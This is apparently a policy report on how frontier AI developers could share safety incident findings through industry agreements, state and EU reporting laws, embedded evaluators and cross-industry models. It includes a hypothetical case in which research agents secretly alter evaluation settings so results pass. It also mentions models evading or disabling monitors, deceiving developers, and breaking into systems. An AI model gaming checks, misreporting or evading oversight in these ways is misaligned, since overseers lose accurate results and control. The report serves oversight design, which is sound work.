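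Alternatively, the government could make the rules. Developers wouldn't violate antitrust law by obeying a law that required them to report dangerous failures or to stop training when a model crossed a defined threshold. Elected officials would decide how much competition to give up. Legislation is probably the best answer for long or industry-wide delays, but Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was coming. Without one, companies would still have to decide whether to tell one another about incidents.

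Most objections to an exemption are objections to an agreed slowdown, and they have much less force against a law that lets one company tell another how its safeguards failed. Congress could therefore pass the bill's protection for sharing, restoring the 2015 Act's exclusion of future plans, and debate the protection for delays separately. Until then, the companies could ask the Justice Department for the kind of letter the power industry got in 2000.

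## Which channels exist now, and do they reach competitors?

Only one existing channel is known to have been built for frontier developers to warn one another privately, and it has six members. The others carry findings to governments, evaluators or company boards, and competitors learn of those findings mainly when someone publishes them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. At first it drew on material its members had already published. When Anthropic described several jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and OpenAI described people misusing its models, the Forum briefed researchers at the other companies on the main lessons.

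In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share unpublished findings too, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in frontier models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be and how they work.
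- **Capabilities of concern**, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and "model autonomy".

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists the Forum's members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing among them is voluntary. The brief lists nine permitted uses for the information a company receives: detecting threats, planning for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, monitoring for misuse, finding and fixing the company's own weak points, safety research, internal safety policies, and training that closes a known safety gap. Companies may not use the information for anything else, including making a model more capable.

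### Does the agreement cover automated research?

The Frontier Model Forum's public descriptions don't mention AI R&D automation. The closest term is "model autonomy", which still appears among the examples on the Forum's overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*. An agent that could run a research project unaided would plausibly count as an example of model autonomy.

A safeguard failure belongs in the first category. Incidents have no category of their own, but the flaw behind an incident would usually belong in one of the existing categories. The Forum argues in its brief that near misses and early signs of trouble are better suited to voluntary sharing than to formal reports, so it presumably wants members to share them.

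Warning signs of acceleration are the hardest findings to classify. "Our research is going 1.8 times as fast" describes a company's work as a whole, not a flaw, a threat, or an ability of a particular model. A member could argue that it is evidence of a capability of concern, but a member that preferred to stay quiet could just as easily argue the opposite. This ambiguity matters less because companies rarely need to keep such measurements secret and can simply publish them.

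The limits on use also protect some kinds of information better than others. If one company sends another a set of test prompts, the recipient can keep them in a folder that only its safety team can open. But if the company reports that agents can now choose good experiments, the recipient's research leaders can't forget that when they plan next year's budget, and they can benefit from it without copying anything or breaking any rule.

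### How much do the members share?

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum's *Progress Update* adds that members used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or hacking that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. By May, the Forum said, sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

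The Forum makes these claims about its own work. In its public accounts, it doesn't say how many warnings were sent, how long they took to arrive, or how many recipients changed anything in response. It also doesn't say what happens to a member that withholds a finding or misuses one.

The Forum could publish how many reports it receives and how long each one stays private without revealing any jailbreaks. The linux-distros list already publishes these figures, even though it handles software flaws that are still secret. Until the Forum does the same, outsiders can't tell whether its channel is busy or carries only a few messages a year.

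Independent assessments of the companies' promises are not very encouraging. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to share information about risks with each other and with governments. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on all eight. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. They could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that privately warned its rivals would have got no credit. But the FLARE-AI survey of reporting systems was not very encouraging either.

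People who work on AI security don't seem to think the problem is solved. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, collected the views of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. They ranked building "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons second for importance, after a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three members of the team work for Irregular, whose misconfigured test machines were behind several of the 2026 break-ins, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if people follow its recommendations. That conflict of interest mostly concerns the recommendations about testing and auditing, which Irregular sells, so it probably affects the ranking for information sharing less.

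### Who is outside the Forum?

In February the Forum planned to try sharing with frontier companies that aren't members, and in May it was still working on this. Developers such as Thinking Machines and Elon Musk's xAI were therefore not included, and neither were any Chinese companies.

The Forum's agreement also does not cover the evaluators and contractors who work for several developers. That is a serious gap, because in the summer of 2026 it was Irregular that told OpenAI about a break-in by one of OpenAI's models. Such a company can see the same fault at multiple clients, but the agreement neither obliges it to report the fault nor gives it a protected way to do so.

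Adding members would bring in more findings, but also more people who could leak them. The Forum could reduce that risk by giving new members only the warnings they can act on, roughly as it did with its early briefings.

### What developers must tell governments

The Forum doesn't handle reports that the law requires. It said so in slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 14 May (NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026)). Three sets of rules matter most here:

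| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | a "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | the state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | a safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | the state, which planned a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |
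| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | a "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

**California.** SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
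- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is hurt, and it is the most relevant to automated research, since an agent that tampers with its monitor could qualify. But the developer has to judge how much the risk has risen. When OpenAI's staff connected the security alert to the message board in June, they thought the test could continue, so they would have been unlikely to file a report about catastrophic risk. The 15 days also start at discovery, so a company that is slow to understand its own agents gets more time to report.

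The largest developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This is the part of the law best suited to reporting a gradual change, such as agents taking over more of the research, but the summary need not include a measurement of speed.

None of this goes to competitors. The emergency office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first consider trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office is to publish an anonymised annual summary, so a rival might wait almost twelve months to read about an incident. If the trend in *TasteVal* held, the leading models would be 16 times as efficient at choosing experiments by then. Because there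 are so few frontier developers, the office may also have to keep its summary vague so that readers can't guess whose incident it was.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. It also treats the sorting of incident reports as one of the choices the state has to get right at the start. Someone in the emergency office will need to recognise which reports another developer should hear about, but the law doesn't currently require this.

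New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. For incidents, the main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California. Singer and colleagues report that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

**Europe.** The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models without undue delay. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply. It turns "undue delay" into numbers:

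- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or rights, to property or to the environment.

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, though it still has to obey the Act. The Act's duties are tied to models on the European market, so it is less clear what a company must report about a research agent it uses only internally. The code also doesn't call for the AI Office to tell other developers what it learns.

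Companies would write less in these reports if rivals were going to read them, so governments have reason to keep them confidential. But an agency could pass on a warning without sharing the report itself. Aviation regulators routinely tell every airline about a faulty part without publishing everything they learned from the airline that reported it. An AI agency could similarly tell all frontier developers that AI agents at one company had used a shared service to communicate, and describe how to check for it. The agency would need staff who could tell which details were useful and which were sensitive, and it would have to send warnings sooner than an annual report would allow.

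### Should a private warning trigger an official report?

The Forum argues in its brief that private sharing and compulsory reporting should stay separate, because companies would tell other members less about problems if doing so created a duty to tell a regulator. The Forum also warns that a law covering too many minor events would make the important ones harder to notice, and that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause by then.

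The objection about deadlines is easy to answer, because under the European code a company first files a brief report, then sends updates and a final report once it knows more. The worry about duties has some force, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and a government could fairly ask why a danger that six competitors know about should be kept from the public authorities. A law can avoid most of the problem by tying the duty to the event. If a company must report that an agent disabled its monitor whether or not it has told anyone else, it gains nothing by withholding the finding from its rivals.

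### Can an evaluator carry a finding to another client?

An embedded evaluator may learn of a failure long before the failure meets any legal definition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) confirms that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and makes their use one of five principles for future legislation.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have this access, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It cut enough from METR's October assessment that whether its redactions are narrow is open to dispute. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

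OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR now works inside both companies, so it could notice that one has solved a problem the other hasn't seen yet. It isn't publicly clear whether METR may tell the other company. Confidentiality terms normally forbid an assessor from telling one client what it learned at another, and neither company appears to have announced an exception. The dependable way for METR to inform both is to publish, after any required redactions and delays.

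Some knowledge will probably reach competitors anyway. If METR's staff saw agents at one company switch off a certain kind of monitor, they would surely check that kind of monitor more closely in their next assessment at another company. The second company would get protection without being told anything about the first. It might also guess what had happened, particularly if METR suddenly asked to test something it had ignored for months.

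A company that worried about this could restrict what its evaluators see, which would make everyone worse off. Settling the matter in the contract would be better. For example, the contract might let an evaluator tell other clients that a problem exists and how to check for it, after giving the first company a few days to object to specific details. Companies that agree to this give up a little control and get the same early warnings from everyone else who agrees.

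### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

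1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they don't hack into or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The clause about hacking presumably responds to the summer's break-ins. But the reports go to higher levels within each company, and the accord as described doesn't require anyone to tell a competitor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and those meetings could become a place to exchange warnings.

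The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

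The companies had wanted the government involved. That plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese summary of The Information's reporting adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The body would have four main jobs:

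- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- settle how companies carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

Common rules for incident reports would be useful even if no developer had to send its reports to a rival. If every developer recorded how many runs it had checked and how it noticed the problem, someone who received two reports could compare them and recognize the same failure in both. But rules about what to record wouldn't determine who receives the reports.

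The working group was still discussing whether the body should test models itself, and how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they might be included later if their models became more capable. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier for smaller competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create such bodies mainly to answer public worry.

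The three companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is overseen by a government agency. But Stan reports that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have. Unless a law required membership, a developer that disliked the reporting rules could leave.

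The same companies turn up in most of these arrangements, with some odd gaps:

| Company | Forum agreement | White House accord | Planned standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | founder |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | founder |
| Google | yes | yes | founder |
| Meta | yes | yes | not expected in the first evaluations |
| Microsoft | yes | no | not a founder |
| Amazon | yes | no | not a founder |
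| xAI | no | yes | not a founder |
| Nvidia | no | yes | not a founder |

Three companies take part in every channel, and they probably have the most findings to share with each other. A developer outside that group may have less experience with powerful research agents and need the warnings more.

### An information-sharing centre for AI

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, like those in other industries, under the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

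That is a different audience from frontier developers. Such an ISAC could warn a hospital that criminals were using a new jailbreak, but it wouldn't be an obvious place to report that research agents had started hiding their mistakes. It could still help after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, when the organisations at risk are those that agents might break into next. Gekker and colleagues' broader proposal would connect AI developers with one another as well as with government and the rest of industry.

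### A line between Washington and Beijing

The US–China incident line is the only one of these arrangements designed to include China's government. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to create what the White House called "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council called them "AI incidents". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

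In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the line as a plan. It would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, public statements hadn't explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement doesn't show that the line has opened.

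Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before the first emergency. This seems right, for the same reason that a developer should start reporting while it has only ordinary results.

Even a well-run line would reach competitors only indirectly. Suppose OpenAI discovered a failure that the Chinese developer Alibaba might share. OpenAI would have to tell the US government, which would have to consider the failure serious enough to mention to Beijing, and Chinese officials would then have to tell Alibaba. Any of the three could fail to pass the warning on. The line could work for warnings about an agent that was attacking computers in both countries. It is much less suitable for news that research is accelerating, which each government might prefer to keep from the other.

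### Operating, announced and proposed

This section describes the channels as of the beginning of December 2026. A channel is called "operating" if people can use it now, even if no one has shown that it works well.

| Channel | Findings covered | Speed | Recipients | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (operating) | vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | not public | six member companies | general updates without counts |
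| California's SB 53 (operating) | critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days or 24 hours; usually every three months for the summaries | state government | anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (due January 2027) | safety incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | state government | yearly report planned |
| EU code of practice (operating) | serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and national authorities | no routine publication of incident reports |
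| Embedded evaluators (operating at Anthropic, agreed at OpenAI) | whatever is within the agreed scope | no fixed deadline known | the host company, then readers of the published report | reports, subject to redaction |
| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | problems found by internal and outside checks | no deadline known | each company's own board | none known |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | safety and security incidents | undecided | undecided | undecided |
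| US–China incident line (planned) | serious incidents involving either country's models | intended to be quick | the other government | undecided |
| AI information-sharing centre (proposed) | security threats involving AI | undecided | mainly operators of critical infrastructure | undecided |

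## How would the possible arrangements handle the same finding?

Alder, a hypothetical frontier developer, uses AI agents to launch its training experiments, read the scores and choose what to try next. An engineer repeats an old experiment by hand and gets a lower score than the one on record. She finds that the agent had changed the evaluation settings to give the model five attempts at each question instead of one. Her team then checks 2,000 experiments and finds that agents changed the evaluation settings in 40 of them (2%) without telling anyone.

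Nobody outside Alder has been hurt, but some of its recent progress may not be real, and agents that can edit a performance test might also edit a safety test. The team is about 60% sure that the cause is Alder's practice of rewarding its agents when their experiments show an improvement. Many other developers probably do the same. The team needs four weeks to check the cause by training a small model without the reward.

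A rival can look for the problem without knowing its cause by comparing the settings its agents used with those its staff approved. If its agents use unapproved settings as often as Alder's do, checking 150 experiments gives the rival about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. It can then lock the settings.

Two other invented companies need to hear about this. Birch, a large rival, will start a big training run 20 days after Alder confirms the problem. Cedar, a small developer that belongs to no industry body, will start one 60 days after. Both will use similar agents to manage the run.

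### Who would know, and when?

Alder could use any of five arrangements. The table assumes that people act promptly and that each arrangement works much like existing versions of it.

| Arrangement | Day 1 | Day 14 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | anyone can read about the problem and the check | Birch and Cedar have checked their agents | anyone can read what Alder learned about the cause |
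| Direct contact between developers | a few people at Birch know | Birch has checked its agents | Birch may know the cause; Cedar and the public know nothing |
| Industry coordinator | the coordinator knows | members, including Birch, have checked their agents | members know the cause; Cedar and the public know nothing |
| Government body first | a few officials know, at most | the agency may have a report; rivals know nothing | rivals know only if the agency has warned them |
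| Outside evaluator | the evaluator's staff at Alder know | the evaluator may have checked Birch's agents too | anyone can read the evaluator's report, minus redactions |

**Immediate publication** would reach both companies in time and do little harm in this case, because criminals can't do much with the news that a company's test scores were wrong. But it would be hard to get Alder to publish on day 1, when it doesn't yet know how many of its results are false. A cautious lawyer would suggest waiting for the four-week test, and by then Birch's training run would be under way.

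**Direct contact** is easier for Alder. Its head of safety could phone a former colleague at Birch that afternoon, and an engineer could take Birch's staff through the check. Felstead says direct cooperation makes this kind of hands-on exchange of expertise possible. But Cedar won't get a call if nobody at Alder knows anyone there. Alder and Birch would also find it hard to prove later that they hadn't discussed their training plans.

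**An industry coordinator** might take a day or two longer, but it could find out how common the problem is. Suppose it has six members, four of which use the suspect reward. Three of those four find altered settings, and the two that don't use the reward find none. This would be some evidence against the reward, but Alder would still need to do its experiment because the pattern could be due to chance. If the reward had nothing to do with the problem, and any three of the six members were equally likely to be affected, all three would be among those four 20% of the time. Members might also hesitate to tell rivals what they reward their agents for, so the coordinator would have to collect the answers privately.

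**A government body** might never hear from Alder, because Alder could reasonably decide that inflated scores don't raise the risk of catastrophe enough to count under California's law. If Alder did report, it would have 15 days to do so, and an official would then have to realise that Birch and Cedar needed to know. In September, the federal government's new framework for advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

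**An outside evaluator** might notice the problem before Alder did. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine training processes as well as finished models, and Alder's problem is in its training process. If the same evaluator also worked at Birch, it could run the check on Birch's agents and report the results without mentioning Alder. Birch would probably believe the results, because an evaluator has no commercial reason to slow Birch down. Cedar is less likely to have an embedded evaluator, and without one it would have to wait for the published report.

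The next table compares the arrangements on six criteria:

| Arrangement | Speed | Reach beyond members | Leak risk | Credibility | Antitrust exposure | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | fast if the company is willing | high | none | high if rivals can check | low | high |
| Direct contact | fastest | very low | low | depends on personal trust | moderate | none |
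| Industry coordinator | a few days | low | moderate | good if several members confirm it | low with strict rules | low |
| Government body first | weeks | high if it issues a warning | low | high if officials have verified it | low | moderate |
| Outside evaluator | days for clients, months for others | low until it publishes | low | high | low if it passes on no plans | moderate |

Publication is the only arrangement that reliably gets the finding to Cedar before day 60, but it is also the one Alder has the most reason to delay.

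### What aviation learned from a near miss

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and barely missed a mountain. The airline quickly warned its own crews but not other airlines, according to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. United also reported the incident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it didn't know what to do with the information (AOPA's *Secret is safe*). Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

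In response, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily tell NASA about mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names of people and companies, and the FAA may not use the reports to discipline anyone (NASA, 2021). The FAA also waives penalties for many reported violations, but only if the violation was inadvertent and the person hasn't been found guilty of another in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached.

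People trust ASRS partly because it has little power. NASA can't punish a pilot or order an airline to fix anything, so it passes warnings to organisations that can. ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*.

AI developers could copy the idea of taking reports from individuals. If Alder's managers decided to keep quiet, the engineer who found the altered settings could still tell somebody outside the company. But removing her name would protect her less than it protects a pilot, because perhaps ten people at Alder know about the settings, while there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. She would need legal protection against being fired. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but she would have to argue that inflated scores were one.

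### What nuclear operators added

The nuclear power industry had a similar failure. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer saw the danger, but no effective warning reached its other customers. Eighteen months later, operators made the same mistake at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and about half the core melted.

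American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. INPO circulates lessons from incidents and also looks for problems itself. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant and grades how well it is run. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

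Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company then had to satisfy both organisations before it could restart the plant.

INPO's methods would be harder to use in AI. In 1979 most American power companies served separate territories, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their plants without helping a competitor. A Birch engineer who spent two weeks inside Alder would learn a great deal about how to beat it. Independent evaluators could do the inspections instead, although they would have less experience of running a frontier developer.

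AI also lacks several of the conditions that make these systems work:

- **A regulator behind the voluntary system.** The White House accord, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments, can't stop an unsafe training run, and no US agency clearly has the power to.
- **An insurer with money at stake.** No insurer is known to set a frontier developer's premiums according to an inspection by its peers.
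- **Legal protection.** The US Department of Veterans Affairs copied ASRS for its hospitals, and Connell credits a law that keeps the hospitals' reports out of lawsuits with helping the system to grow. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement lacks such protection and proposes a safe harbour for sharing attacks such as data poisoning. But nobody attacked Alder, so a safe harbour limited to attacks might not cover its warning.
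- **Experienced analysts.** ASRS has experts in every branch of aviation. Gekker and colleagues note that few people understand both machine learning and cybersecurity well enough to analyse AI incidents.

These gaps matter most for reports that would embarrass the company. Developers can start exchanging simple technical warnings without an insurer or a new regulator, but a voluntary system is unlikely to uncover everything that INPO would.

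### Should a warning lead to a pause?

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers respond to some warnings by pausing together. Felstead describes their scheme, called coordinated pausing, in five steps:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
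3. Other developers hear about the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes the other developers stop:

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | public pressure | a company that pauses alone may simply lose its lead |
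| Pausing agreement | a contract between the developers, with a third party running the tests | it may be an illegal restriction on output |
| Mutual auditor | each developer's own contract with the same auditor | legal risk remains, and a mistake by one auditor could stop everyone |
| Pausing requirement | a law or regulation | legislators may take too long |

The record of voluntary pausing is mixed. In 2023 an open letter asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its own model training and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acted without any agreement and stopped only the activity that seemed dangerous. That kind of pause disrupts a developer's work much less than stopping training, so a rival is more likely to copy it.

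For anything larger, both companies now look to governments. In June, OpenAI said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, "must ultimately determine the rules" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, but proposed legislation that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Coordinated pausing would have trouble with Alder's finding. The scheme starts when a model fails a test, but Alder's agents have been changing the tests, so a dangerous model might pass. An outside tester would help only if the agents couldn't access the tester's settings. It's also unclear which of Birch's models would count as "similar". If the reward caused the tampering, any model trained with it might count, but Birch would have to reveal how it trains its models before anyone could decide.

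The rule against publishing related research presumably exists to stop dangerous methods from spreading. Applied too broadly, it would also stop Alder from telling Cedar how to check its agents.

Developers would also have bad incentives. A company might test less thoroughly if a failed test would stop the whole industry, while one that was behind might welcome a failure that delayed the leader. Felstead quotes Anthropic's condition that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", none of which Alder can specify on day 1.

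Alder can stop its agents from changing evaluation settings, repeat its important tests by hand and carry on with other work. Birch and Cedar can do the same. A wider pause would make more sense if the agents, once locked out of the settings, found other ways to falsify results.

### A combined design

The most defensible arrangement would combine an early alert, a short embargo, a neutral coordinator, a fixed publication date and a way for outsiders to take part. Alder's finding would go through it like this:

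1. **Day 1.** Alder sends a report to the coordinator and a copy to a government office.
2. **Day 2.** The coordinator sends an alert to every registered developer, evaluator and testing contractor. It says that one developer's agents changed evaluation settings in about 2% of experiments, and that recipients should check at least 150 of their own and lock the settings. It doesn't name Alder, mention the suspected cause or ask anyone to stop training.
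3. **Days 2 to 7.** Recipients privately tell the coordinator whether they found the same thing. Alder can also discuss the suspected cause with the coordinator and with anyone who is willing to help test it.
4. **Day 7.** The coordinator publishes the alert and the number of developers that found the problem.
5. **Day 90.** Alder publishes a full account under its own name, including when its staff first noticed something wrong and whether the reward was to blame. If Alder doesn't publish, the coordinator publishes what it knows.

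The alert puts speed and usefulness ahead of completeness, as Gekker and colleagues advise. It contains only the outer layers of the finding (the problem, the check and the remedy), so a leak would do little damage. At the leak rate in the earlier invented example, there would be about a 6% chance that one of 60 people leaked it within the week.

The coordinator would set the publication date when it sent the alert, and commercial embarrassment wouldn't be a reason to change it. The coordinator could extend the embargo to 30 days if attackers could use the information, for instance if Alder had found a way past a misuse filter. If the information leaked early, the coordinator would publish immediately.

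Birch would hear on day 2, 18 days before its training run. Cedar would hear on day 2 if it had registered and on day 7 if it hadn't, still 53 days before its own run. Neither company would have promised Alder anything or learned Alder's plans, so the antitrust exposure should be low. A business review letter approving the rules in advance would lower it further.

Naming Alder on day 90 is the most debatable part. ASRS removes company names permanently, and Alder might be more willing to report if it could stay anonymous. But with so few developers, rivals and journalists would probably work out who it was. The public also has a stronger claim to know about a failure at a company than about a mistake by one pilot. It would be better to protect the engineers who report problems than to hide the company. A regulator could still encourage companies to report by promising not to punish an honest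 mistake on the basis of a report filed promptly, with exceptions, like those in the ASRS rules, for deliberate violations.

In return, Alder would have 90 days to investigate before it had to explain itself. If three other developers found the same problem, the published count would show that Alder wasn't unusually careless.

The coordinator shouldn't be a developer, or an agency that could punish one. A publicly funded centre with its own technical staff, like CERT/CC, would be a good model. The Frontier Model Forum could start sooner because it already has secure channels and a signed agreement, but it would need to admit non-members to the alert list and accept publication dates that its members couldn't veto.

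### Would this create a private club?

Smaller developers already have reason to worry about being left out. In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models. Only participating companies would get the details, leaving other companies, researchers and US allies to guess, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about this.

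A new sharing body could easily repeat the mistake. *AI Integrity* proposes an information-sharing centre made up of five named developers, four cloud providers and the national security agencies. Neither Cedar nor a testing contractor like Irregular would be a member.

The combined design reduces the problem in two ways. Anyone who trains frontier models, runs research agents or tests them for others could register for alerts without a vote by existing members. After seven days, unregistered companies could read the same warning. Gekker and colleagues suggest fees and contribution requirements to discourage free riding. Those are reasonable for companies that want help with an investigation, but Cedar should get the basic alert free, because other people would also suffer if Cedar didn't receive it.

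Large developers would still have some advantages, since they could help investigate the cause and would probably have more influence over what counted as worth an alert. To limit this, the coordinator should publish how many reports it received, how many it turned into alerts and how long that took. Anyone whose report didn't become an alert should remain free to publish it. Karpf would probably still object that the industry was policing itself, and with good reason if the developers controlled the coordinator's budget. The copy to government helps only if an official with the power to act reads it.

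### Would early alerts spread false alarms?

Some alerts would be wrong. NASA doesn't verify the reports it receives, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. But its analysts screen them, and it has issued only about one alert for every 280 reports, just over 8,150 in total. In each alert, NASA asks the responsible organisation to evaluate a possible hazard and lets that organisation decide whether anything needs fixing.

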